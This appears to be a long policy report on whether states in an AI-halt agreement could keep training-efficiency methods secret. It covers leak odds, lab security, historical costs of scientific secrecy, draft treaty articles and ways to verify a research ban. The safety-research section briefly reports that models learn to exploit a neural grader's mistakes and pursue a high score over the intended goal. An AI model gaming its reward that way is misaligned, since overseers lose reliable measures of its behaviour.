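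A late theft is also more damaging in AI than in the Soviet case, because the Soviet Union needed only one working design, whereas AI methods improve every year and unpublished ones accumulate. In the worked example, a non-party that relies on its own research needs 5.7 years to reach the capability. Stealing all the parties' methods after one year immediately halves the compute it needs and saves it about ten months. Stealing them after three years cuts the compute needed to an eighth. The non-party then has the capability after about 3.1 years, as early as if every method had leaked on the day it was discovered.

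This assumes that the non-party can use the methods at once and that they work as well for it as for the parties. But it shows why a good record of secrecy can be misleading, since one theft at the end of the third year would cancel all the time that secrecy had gained.

### Locking down the laboratories

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Aschenbrenner argued that American companies were giving their secrets away. He complained that thousands of people had access to the most important ones, that companies did almost no background checks, and that researchers gossiped at parties. He estimated that stealing these secrets would be worth as much to China as having a cluster at least ten times larger.

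Aschenbrenner thought the secrets were defensible because perhaps only dozens of people at a company needed the details of a breakthrough. If each person had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking per year, as assumed earlier, a group of 50 would have a 95% chance of keeping a secret for a year, compared with less than 1% for a group of 5,000. These chances are not really independent when a foreign state is looking for the weakest member of the group. He also pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though some of their employees told him they could ruin their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation with a competitor. However, these firms mostly face theft by competitors rather than by intelligence services.

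He replied to the objection that strict security would slow research by saying that American developers would do better to work at 90% of their present speed and keep all the benefit than to work at full speed and instantly lose it to China. Each company resists because strict security would slow it down while its competitors carried on at full speed, so he wanted all of them to accept the same burden. Parties that had agreed to halt their research would have even less reason to worry about speed.

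His argument assumes that secrecy would leave China far behind. He expected American companies to be years ahead by default, and predicted that without better security they would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. Two years later the best open models, most of them Chinese, were only a few months behind. That fits his prediction of what would happen if the secrets leaked, but it would also fit if Chinese developers used published work, distilled American models and found the rest themselves. DeepSeek's account of R1 supports the second explanation for at least one important method. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research every night, but offered no evidence.

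A company probably also could not protect its secrets from a major state. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who thought that even after companies ran a crash programme to improve security, China could probably still steal a model's weights if it made this its first priority. He concludes that only a government could provide enough protection, since it can vet employees thoroughly and imprison those who leak. Yet he admits that governments have a mixed record, and his list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the United States government.

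Los Alamos is the most discouraging precedent. Scientists lived with their families on a fenced site in the New Mexico desert, where censors read the mail and the army restricted travel. The site had several of the features of RAND's level 5, yet at least four people there spied for the Soviet Union: Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, had wanted the groups' work kept strictly separate, but the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists discuss problems across groups. These discussions helped them solve problems quickly but also helped Fuchs learn about the whole bomb.

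Compartments would limit what each spy could take. Suppose the parties had divided the three years of secret methods in the worked example into five compartments of equal value. A spy in one compartment would save the non-party about six months instead of 2.6 years, and a state that wanted everything would have to succeed five times. But the most valuable insights may not divide evenly. If one compartment held an insight as important as the transformer, a single spy might be able to take most of the value.

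Aschenbrenner takes some comfort from his view that China had not yet made AI its top priority in 2024, so American security only had to stay ahead of fairly ordinary espionage. An agreement could change that, because by announcing that certain methods were too dangerous to share, the parties would tell every non-party what was worth stealing, possibly years before the parties had the buildings and vetted staff to protect it.

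## What secrecy costs the parties' own science

Rules that protect a method from spies also prevent colleagues from using or correcting it. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly accepted that strict security would greatly reduce productivity and collaboration, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. Whether it is worth it for the parties to an agreement depends on how much their research would slow down and whether they want it to be fast.

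### How closed research loses time

Researchers who can't see each other's results repeat each other's failures. In the hypothetical example of testing methods at scale, finding one that worked took 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Five companies that each ran the search alone would use 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP in total, four fifths of it on repetition. Some repetition is useful, since a second team may confirm a doubtful result, but repeating the whole search is an inefficient way to get that confirmation.

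Compartments cause the same problem inside a single company. Under RAND's highest security level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this rule particularly challenging for AI, because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas.

Closed groups also keep their mistakes for longer. If OpenAI had kept its 2020 scaling rule secret and its competitor DeepMind had kept the Chinchilla correction secret, OpenAI might have gone on wasting compute. The correction also contained an error. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered data from a chart in the Chinchilla paper and found that one of the paper's three estimates did not fit the data. Its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. One of the Chinchilla researchers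 then confirmed that the program fitting the curve had stopped too early.

Outsiders have found mistakes even in the secret work of very capable agencies. In 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let officials with a warrant decode them. The National Security Agency had designed the system and kept its cipher secret. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested a related device and found that a user could forge the field that gave officials access. The check protecting that field was only 16 bits long, so a computer could defeat it by trial and error in less than an hour.

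Secrecy can also make hiring harder. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Scott Stern, 2004) compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that firms that let scientists publish offered markedly lower pay. Apple, long known for its secrecy, announced in December 2016 that its AI researchers could publish, and many observers thought it was trying to attract better researchers. But high pay seems to make up for a ban on publishing, since OpenAI has hired thousands of people, very few of whom publish regularly.

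Universities can't make up for secrecy with money, because their doctoral students have to publish a thesis and their hiring committees judge people largely by their papers. Many American universities refuse to do classified work on campus for this reason. If the parties restricted a broad area of machine learning, academics would probably move to other subjects, and fewer students would learn how frontier models work. Even parties that had halted frontier research would need some of those students later as safety researchers and inspectors.

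### The collapse of international science after 1914

These losses are hard to measure because nobody can observe the discoveries that secrecy prevented. The best evidence comes from events that suddenly cut off some scientists but affected others in the same country much less.

*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studies the First World War, which divided most of the scientific world into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. A German chemistry journal that used to reach Harvard's library in 26 days took about 500 days in 1917. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926.

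The economists followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. They compared scientists whose fields had depended on leading research from the enemy camp with those whose fields had depended on research from home. American biochemists, for example, had relied heavily on German work. Before the war, 32% of their citations to leading research went to the Central camp, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by 33% relative to the biologists'. Scientists in fields like biochemistry also became much less likely to write a paper that led to a Nobel Prize nomination, and they introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. The gap in publications had not closed by 1930.

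The war disrupted science in other ways, but these don't seem to explain the result. Iaria and colleagues collected more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who had relied on foreign research did not die in disproportionate numbers. The result also held after excluding chemists, who did most of the weapons work. Citations to the enemy's pre-war papers did not fall disproportionately, so scientists probably didn't know about the newer papers, rather than refusing to cite them.

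The 33% is a difference between two groups, so it doesn't measure how much science as a whole slowed. It measures the loss to scientists who could no longer read other people's work. If the parties withheld know-how, most of the scientists in that position would be in non-parties. The parties' own scientists could still read whatever non-parties published, unless those states imposed restrictions in return. The study is therefore better evidence that withholding research hurts outsiders than that it hurts those who withhold it.

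The parties would do the same kind of damage to themselves if they also hid their work from one another, though the loss might be smaller. Iaria and colleagues estimated a decline about half as large for scientists who had relied on research from foreign allies, and the estimate was not statistically significant.

Losing access to the top 1% of papers reduced output at least twice as much as losing access to the top 3%. This seems to favour a narrow restriction, which would set non-parties back while leaving most research open, provided reviewers could identify the best papers before publication. The economists identified the top 1% by counting citations up to the present day, which a reviewer can't do when deciding whether to withhold a new paper.

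### Secret patents in the Second World War

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, examined secrecy orders that the US government imposed on its own inventors. The US Patent Office issued more than 11,000 of these orders from 1940 to 1945, about one for every 25 patents filed. At the height of the war, they covered more than half of the filings in the most affected fields, such as radar and cryptography. The office lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945, which made it possible to compare inventors' behaviour before and after.

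Gross ranked firms by the share of their wartime patent applications in each field that the government had ordered secret. The higher the share, the more likely a firm was to stop patenting in that field after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. The effect was concentrated among firms with fewer than 20 earlier patents and firms without a wartime research contract. Patent records can't prove that these firms invented less, because some may have begun keeping their inventions secret. Gross thinks it more likely that they invented less, since large firms would have found it easier to switch to trade secrecy, yet small firms reacted more strongly.

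He also searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for technical terms that had first appeared in wartime patent titles. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions. In the 1949 edition, the difference was no longer significant.

Other inventors built less on patents that had been kept secret for longer. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), which draws on an earlier version of Gross's study, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, which could have been secret for up to five years. The difference is modest, but citation counts leave out inventions that were never made because the idea was hidden.

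The orders do seem to have kept inventions secret. New terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or in the wider literature until the war ended. This was partly because of the war itself, which gave inventors patriotic reasons to comply and during which censors read mail to foreign countries.

Secrecy would probably hurt an AI company less than it hurt these firms. The orders often left inventors able to use an invention only internally, but that is how an AI company normally profits from a training method. Gross suggests that firms which already rely on secrecy could even benefit if the orders hurt their rivals. The closest equivalent to his small firms would be a start-up that has invented an optimizer and hopes to license it. A halt would also hurt large companies by preventing them from using a new method to train a frontier model, but they would suffer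 that loss whether or not the method was secret.

### Investigations of researchers with Chinese ties

Two recent studies look at what happens when a government discourages collaboration without classifying anything. In 2018 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American academic medical research, began investigating grant holders for undisclosed foreign ties, mostly to China. By 2023, according to *Science*, it had raised concerns about 246 scientists, of whom 103 had lost their jobs. The Justice Department ran a parallel programme, the China Initiative, from November 2018 to February 2022. It prosecuted some academics for failing to disclose Chinese funding or posts, and several of these cases collapsed.

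In *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science* (2024), Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues followed more than 113,000 American life scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared scientists who had worked with colleagues in China with scientists who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. After the investigations began, the first group became less productive relative to the second, particularly when highly cited papers counted for more. The decline was greatest in fields with the most NIH money and the most collaboration with China. The vast majority of these scientists were never investigated, so much of the effect probably came from fear, lost collaborators or both.

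In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared Chinese researchers who had American co-authors with those who had European ones. After the China Initiative began, the average quality of the first group's papers fell, and so did the quality of their co-authors. The declines were largest for the most productive researchers and for those in fields that Americans dominated.

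A government that wanted to slow Chinese science might count the second result as a success, but the first was a loss to its own science. Both studies measure the effect of suspicion on collaboration rather than the effect of secrecy, since the work remained legal and publishable. Jia and colleagues also studied the life sciences, where a project may depend on a partner's patients or samples, whereas an AI researcher who loses a foreign co-author can still download the code. The studies are most relevant to controls on people, which could frighten many researchers who know nothing secret and lead some of them to emigrate.

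### What an agreement would add to commercial secrecy

All these cases began with fairly open exchange, which leading AI companies have largely abandoned. These companies already repeat each other's experiments and lack outside reviewers for their best methods, so an agreement can't introduce those problems. It would mainly affect researchers who still publish, such as academics, smaller companies and independent programmers.

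As a rough calculation, suppose a third of the parties' useful insights come from people who still publish, and restrictions cut those people's output by a third, as they did for the American biochemists. The parties' progress would slow by a ninth, so they would lose about six weeks each year. A four-month lead in methods over a non-party whose research did not slow would be gone in three years, or in one year if the parties' whole field lost a third of its output.

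Both assumptions are guesses, and the first could easily be too low or too high. The leading companies can draw on public work, as Moonshot did with Muon, but their own unpublished experiments are far larger than any a university can afford. The non-party would probably slow down as well, because its researchers also read the parties' papers.

An agreement might even reduce duplicated work if the parties shared their results within a closed group, since companies that now hide their methods from each other could stop repeating each other's failures. Competition law and commercial rivalry make this difficult today, but a government could override both for security reasons, as the United States did in the Second World War when it had rubber and oil companies share their patents and technical information on synthetic rubber.

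But pooling makes leaks more likely. At the leak rate assumed earlier, an insight known to 300 people has a 74% chance of staying secret for a year. If five companies with 300 such people each pool their insights, 1,500 people know each insight and the chance falls to 22%. The parties could instead share only lists of failed ideas, which would prevent much of the duplication, but those lists would also greatly help a non-party that obtained them.

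### Safety research

Slower progress on safety should worry the parties, even if slower progress on efficiency does not. Some safety research can continue in public without revealing how developers train their models, but other safety research depends on the know-how that the parties want to hide.

| Type of safety research | What researchers need | Help to a non-party if published |
|---|---|---|
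| Testing for dangerous abilities | Access to the model, sometimes without its safeguards | Usually little, though a high score may reveal that a new method works |
| Studying a model's internal workings | The weights | Usually little, though a finding may suggest a better design |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | The raw reasoning and some knowledge of how training shaped it | Some, particularly if the paper includes reasoning that others can use for distillation |
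| Training a model to behave as intended | A strong base model and post-training methods | Often a lot, because the same methods can improve performance |

The clearest case in the last row is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an early version in 2017 to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022 OpenAI used the method on language models and found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Reviewers could not have published the safety insight without also revealing how to get more useful answers from a much smaller model, because the same method did both.

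DeepSeek's warning that models learn to exploit a neural grader's mistakes is similarly useful to both groups. Safety researchers can learn from it that a model may pursue a high score instead of the intended goal, and a rival developer can learn how to avoid a failed training run. Studies of a model's internal workings can also have unexpected uses. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text. Later that year a Stanford-led team used tests based on this ability to design H3, a network layer that handles long texts with less computation than the transformer's usual mechanism.

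These examples rule out a clean division between safety and efficiency, but reviewers could still sort most papers by asking whether a reader could use the paper to train a more capable model with the same compute. A report that a model helped testers plan a cyberattack would normally pass, and so would a method for detecting lies in an existing open-weight model. A new way to reward good behaviour during training would need closer examination. For borderline papers, authors could publish the risk they found but leave out the training details, which would correspond to one of the lower levels on Hagendorff's scale of disclosure. That would warn other developers but make it hard for them to check the result.

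Sharing within a closed group is a better option for training methods that also improve safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results without exchanging training recipes. Parties could go further and let cleared safety researchers from every member country read one another's methods.

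A closed group would still exclude most of the people who now find problems. Academics and independent researchers have done much of their work on open-weight models, and if new releases stopped, they would be studying systems that fell further behind every year. Secrecy would also make it easier for companies and governments to hide dangers in their own projects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection from their second security level upwards, but an employee can only report a problem to someone cleared to hear about it. The parties would need an independent body with full access and the right to publish its conclusions.

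The parties might also want non-parties to have safety methods, since an accident abroad could harm everyone. Nuclear weapons offer a partly encouraging precedent, because the United States found it easy to share the general idea of a safety device but much harder to share the working technology. In 1962 it began to fit some of its weapons in Europe with electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use. An American official described the idea in a public speech that December, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. After September 2001, American officials considered giving such locks to Pakistan. According to the New York Times, they decided that the law did not allow it, and Pakistani officials suspected that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

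### Fast progress as a form of security

The classic American argument against secrecy in science comes from *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report after the physicist Dale Corson, who chaired the National Academy of Sciences panel that wrote it. The panel found universities responsible for very little of the leakage to the Soviet Union. Several months into the panel's work, the Defense Department objected to unclassified papers at an optics conference in San Diego, and authors withdrew more than 100 of them at the last minute.

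The report contrasted security by secrecy with "security by accomplishment". It argued that the United States was ahead because its scientists could criticize and build on each other's results, which let them work quickly. Controls would slow them down, while the Soviet Union would gain little from openness if its industry was slow to turn papers into products. A country in that position is safer if it continues to advance quickly and lets its rival read its older results.

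The panel did accept limits on a few unclassified subjects if they met all four of its conditions. The technology had to be developing fast, with little time between basic science and application. It had to have direct military uses, or be dual-use and involve production techniques. Its transfer had to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. Finally, the United States had to be the only source, or any other sources had to be friendly countries with equally secure controls. For government-contracted research that met these conditions, the panel suggested letting officials see a paper when its authors submitted it and giving them 60 days to request changes, but no power to forbid publication. Directive 189 later rejected this middle category, leaving research either classified or unrestricted.

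Efficiency know-how can meet the first three conditions, at least when it would bring a dangerous model within a particular state's reach. It fails the fourth as long as capable developers outside the agreement publish their methods. If China and the United States both joined and enforced the rules, many more insights would meet all four.

The argument for security by accomplishment also assumes that the country wants to go faster. Parties that have agreed to slow AI down may welcome some of the delay that the Corson panel feared. At g = 3, the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP takes a little over four years. If closed science slowed algorithmic progress by a third, it would take more than six, and the parties could keep the same compute limits for two years longer.

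This reply works only if the non-party slows down too, and if the slowdown affects dangerous capabilities more than safety research, defences and harmless uses such as medicine. Secrecy does not ensure either by itself. If the parties' research slows by a third while the non-party finds or steals what it needs, the parties have weakened their own defences for no benefit. A direct limit on dangerous research would slow that research more predictably than secrecy, without hiding safe work from the people who could check it.

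In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similarly mixed conclusion. He distinguished openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. In the short term, he expected most openness to be beneficial because more people could use and improve the technology. Over the longer term, he worried that openness about science and source code would bring competitors closer together. A developer with a six-month lead can spend four months on extra safety work and still finish first, but not if openness cuts its lead to two months.

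Bostrom was more confident about openness on safety measures and goals, which he thought was plausibly good in both the short and the long term. He also noted that the value of speed depends on whose interests count. People alive today might gain a great deal from getting advanced AI sooner, for instance if it led to medical advances in time to save them. For future generations, a delay of some years matters much less than whether the transition to advanced AI goes well.

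One argument for closed science depends on the leader using its lead to work on safety, but a company could just as easily use it to build a more capable model. An agreement could remove that choice by banning the more capable model. The parties would then have a reason to protect their lead that companies in an open race lack, though they would still have to fund the safety research and let enough people see the methods to do it well.

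## Writing the restrictions into an agreement and checking them

The parties have to agree on which know-how to restrict and how to catch anyone who shares it, whatever pace of research they prefer. The fullest draft of such rules is the one Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It puts the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council, on which each has a veto, and gives the daily work to a Coalition Technical Body. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

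### The draft's rules on research

Article VIII restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose AI if they would significantly raise its capabilities or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required". It also restricts research into ways to train a model on many scattered chips, better ways to make AI chips, and better chip designs. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities.

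The Technical Body then sorts restricted research into two categories, controlled and prohibited. Scientists may continue controlled research if their government monitors it and lets the Technical Body review it. Nobody may do prohibited research, and parties may not "assist, encourage, or share" it. That rules out funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing it, as well as supplying controlled tools or chips. Scher and colleagues made the list long because a project can cross borders. A company in one country might hire an engineer in another to operate chips in a third, and each government would have to stop the part of the work in its own country.

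The wording on computational resources clearly covers efficiency know-how, but the text leaves gaps. The ban on sharing covers only prohibited research, so a party could apparently let its scientists publish controlled research. It is also unclear whether the ban covers methods that companies discovered before the agreement, when the research was legal. Under a halt, those older methods would make up nearly all the unpublished know-how worth guarding, so parties that wanted to lengthen the lag would have to mention them explicitly. The word "dramatically" is also vague. A method that halves the compute for a training run might not count as dramatic, but five such methods together could cut the compute 32-fold.

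If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the Technical Body can immediately change which research is restricted. The change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it for longer.

Article IX covers enforcement. Each party needs an agency that explains the rules to researchers, punishes violations and runs a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. To check on each other, the United States and China could interview people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country present. They could also track where these people work, and here the drafters cite the Science and Technology Center that employed former Soviet weapons scientists. Finally, the two countries could place auditors inside high-risk organizations, such as former AI developers.

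### Measures against states outside

The draft relies mainly on hardware controls to restrict non-parties. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft explains that the drafters chose to control AI primarily through chips because software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. Under Article VI, parties would normally refuse to sell non-parties AI chips or the equipment for making them. A non-party could still rent chips in a party's data centre, but inspectors would monitor how it used them, and the parties could also ban such rentals.

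In an essay on states that stay outside, the MIRI Technical Governance Team expects a non-party to have fewer useful chips over time as they wear out and become obsolete. Training methods don't wear out, though better ones may replace them. The team's main answer to the spread of know-how is that the duty not to assist still applies to people who go abroad. A researcher who moved to a non-party to do prohibited work would risk arrest, and the coalition would fund jobs in safer research, which would make such people more expensive for a non-party to hire. The team also warns that a party might secretly move its own prohibited research to a non-party.

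A party that withdraws from the agreement must give a year's notice and give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable, but its researchers keep what they have learned. Scher and colleagues foresaw that a state could similarly join, build up a chip industry and then leave, so they require the Executive Council's unanimous approval for every transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between parties. They propose no similar check before one party teaches another an efficient training method.

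### An earlier draft and the nuclear treaty

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, set the same upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but handled better algorithms differently. His draft defines an "algorithmic improvement" as an advance that either raises capabilities or cuts the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the limit, which he expected them to lower as methods improved. The draft doesn't restrict research on algorithmic improvements or the sharing of them.

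Lowering the limit works only for a time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the parties would have to cut the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²¹ FLOP within about six years and four months. By Scher and colleagues' estimates of chip performance, 16 H100s can do 10²¹ FLOP in under 18 hours. The parties would then have to police runs that a small company could carry out, while a non-party could ignore the limit.

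Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 deals with sharing more directly. The five states that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers may not transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", or "assist, encourage, or induce" a state without nuclear weapons to make them. The ban applies to recipients inside and outside the treaty, and it covers advice as well as hardware. MIRI modelled Article I of its proposed agreement on this article, and the sharing ban in its Article VIII uses nearly the same verbs.

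The nuclear treaty has two advantages that an AI agreement would lack. A bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium, and inspectors can weigh and count both. A weapon design also has few civilian uses, whereas a method for training dangerous models more cheaply usually works for harmless ones too. Even so, no inspectorate checks whether the nuclear powers keep their promise not to help other states get nuclear weapons. China is believed to have given Pakistan a weapon design in the early 1980s, and a copy turned up in Libya in 2004, twelve years after China joined the treaty.

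### Twenty-eight ways to check

In a June 2026 paper, Scher examines how governments could verify a ban on AI research. The paper lists 28 mechanisms in four groups and ranks each group informally by weighing benefits against drawbacks.

| What the mechanisms target | Number | Ranked highest | Ranked lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Known high-risk organizations | 12 | Code review by AI | Controlled workplaces |
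| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Chips that run only approved models |
| Spread of AI systems and know-how | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research | Guarding algorithms and data |

Scher has the most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for finding secret projects. He suggests paying informants, as the American securities regulator does. The regulator offers them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Tracking chips is a poor way to find small projects. The draft lets anyone own as many as 16 H100s without monitoring, but about half of the innovations Barnett catalogued needed no more than eight, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of even that size.

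He expects the law itself to deter much frontier research, because most people and companies obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. He guesses that a ban would cut the effort devoted to this research to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

Inspectors can review training runs for new methods without having to find the researchers. A team that discovers a better training method on a small hidden cluster needs a large cluster to get much out of it, and nearly all large clusters are under inspection. If inspectors read the code for every large run, they can spot the new method there. The same review would reduce the value of know-how that leaks from one party to another, but it wouldn't affect training in a non-party's own data centres.

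Guarding existing algorithms comes last in its group. Scher expects it to help mainly at the start, and the rates used earlier show why. If the parties halt their research and a hidden project starts with public methods four months behind theirs, then at g = 3 the project needs about 1.4 times as much compute as the parties would. If its own research cuts the requirement by a factor of 1.5 a year, it makes up the difference in about 11 months. So even an inspector who knew that no secret had leaked could not tell, a year later, what the hidden project was able to build.

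### More parties, more places to leak

Each state that joins leaves one fewer place for forbidden research, but it also adds people who may learn the restricted methods. Under Article VIII, each party appoints a representative to the division that reviews controlled research and receives reports of accidental discoveries. With 100 members, that division could become the best place in the world to learn about restricted methods.

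If each party had an independent 2% chance a year of leaking a secret, two parties would have a 96% chance of keeping it for a year. Twenty parties would have a 67% chance, and a hundred would have a 13% chance.

In one real case, West German designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, leaked through a company in a partner country. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had pooled their centrifuge work in the early 1970s in a consortium called Urenco. In 1974 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor, helped translate German centrifuge documents. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with knowledge of the designs and the companies that made the parts. Pakistan based its enrichment programme on this knowledge, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

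The obvious remedy is to give members different levels of access. A state with no frontier developers could promise not to publish or host restricted research without seeing the restricted methods. This would suit the United States and China, but smaller states would have to obey rules whose reasons they could not examine, which might discourage them from joining.

### What inspectors need to see

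Under the draft, anyone who trains a model with more than 10²² FLOP must first hand over all the training code and give the Technical Body supervised access to the data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run in writing. They work at the training site and may not take away any storage devices, but a capable inspector would remember a short insight.

The agreement may also limit training runs to techniques on an approved list. To decide whether a technique is new, reviewers have to know what companies could already do, including anything they never published. A state outside the agreement would have reason to steal the list, because it would show which methods the leading developers consider useful.

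Two versions of the draft handle this problem in opposite ways. In the 2025 report by Scher and colleagues, the Technical Body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has an international agency keep what it learns about a declared run to itself unless it finds a violation. The second rule protects secrets better, but the United States and China would have to trust the agency's staff to recognize cheating.

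Governments have refused inspections before to protect secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose companies' trade secrets and its own biodefence work. The convention still has no routine inspections.

Inspectors can sometimes check a fact with equipment that reveals nothing else. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on instruments that would examine plutonium in a closed container and show only a green or red light. They never put the instruments into regular use, partly because each side had to be sure that the other had not tampered with them.

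Scher proposes a similar approach for software, in which an AI system would read a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only findings that bear on compliance. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the AI system. A report that the company had used a new training algorithm would reveal some information, though much less than the algorithm itself would.

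Inspectors also need enough expertise to understand what they find. In 1946 a group of American officials and scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that an agency that only policed atomic energy would fall behind the people it policed. They proposed an international authority that would do its own research. Miotti's agency would likewise study highly powerful AI systems. Its inspectors would be more competent than those of an agency that only read reports, but its laboratory would hold some of the world's most valuable know-how.

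### Secrecy as a cover for cheating

A laboratory that guards old methods can look just like a laboratory that develops new methods. Both have vetted staff, compartmented information, isolated computers and an official reason to turn visitors away. If the parties adopted the stricter security levels that RAND describes, every frontier developer would have security measures that could also hide a violation.

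The Soviet Union used this kind of cover after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It set up Biopreparat, an organization that officially did civilian pharmaceutical research, and employed thousands of people there to develop weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. His case supports Scher's high ranking of whistleblowers, but he came forward after the programme had been running for about 15 years.

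Article X of Scher and colleagues' agreement cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop someone from reporting a violation to the coalition or to a party, and it offers informants and their families asylum. A researcher bound to lifetime secrecy could therefore legally tell a foreign government about a hidden training run. But the researcher might reveal restricted methods in the process, or take them to the country that granted asylum. The parties would probably have to accept that risk, since the leak would at least be to another party.

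The draft's surprise inspections are weaker. A state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a request from the Executive Council, but the request must be unanimous. The United States and China are the Council's only initial members, so each could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though Scher notes that nobody has ever used the procedure. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes a 15-member Council that could order an inspection by majority vote. Major powers would find that harder to accept, but it would make secrecy much less useful to a state that cheats.

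### The record of COCOM

From 1950 to 1994, Western governments coordinated controls on what the Soviet bloc could buy through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which kept shared lists of restricted goods and technology. COCOM had 17 members by the end. It was based on an informal understanding rather than a treaty, made decisions unanimously and had no power to punish anyone.

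COCOM made advanced equipment slower and more expensive for the Soviet Union to obtain. Soviet computers fell years behind Western ones, even though their designers copied IBM machines. Central planning also caused much of that lag, so historians disagree about how much of it was due to COCOM. The controls also cost exporters money, and a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated the cost to the American economy at $9.3 billion in 1985.

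Companies in member states could still cheat. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied a Leningrad shipyard with computer-controlled machines for shaping propellers, after describing them to the Japanese authorities as simpler models. COCOM found out from an employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal. American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines quieter, although the submarines had already begun to improve.

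COCOM's lists consisted mostly of products. In 1976 a Pentagon task force led by Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments argued that this was a mistake and that the United States should worry most about design and manufacturing know-how, because a buyer who had it could keep producing after the sale. Three years later Congress told the Pentagon to list technologies critical to the military. The list ran to hundreds of pages, and critics complained that it was far too broad to guide licensing decisions. Officials who tried to list every important AI training method might easily produce a list with the same problem.

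Woodward and Rogoyski observe that COCOM restricted machines and blueprints, whereas the American order to Anthropic in June 2026 restricted access to a running service. Efficiency know-how is more like the blueprints, except that using a machine-tool blueprint required a factory.

### Wassenaar and intrusion software

COCOM's successor is the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996. It has 42 members, including Russia but not China, and each member decides how to apply the shared lists. In December 2013 the members extended the lists to cover tools for creating and controlling "intrusion software", which gets around a computer's defences. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. Scher calls the 2013 change the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software.

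The entry also covered technology for developing intrusion software. That part caused the most trouble, because security researchers routinely explain to foreign colleagues how an attack works so that the weakness can be fixed. When the Commerce Department proposed an American version of the rule in May 2015, it received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Later that year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications. The United States went back to the other members, who agreed in 2017 to exempt disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry.

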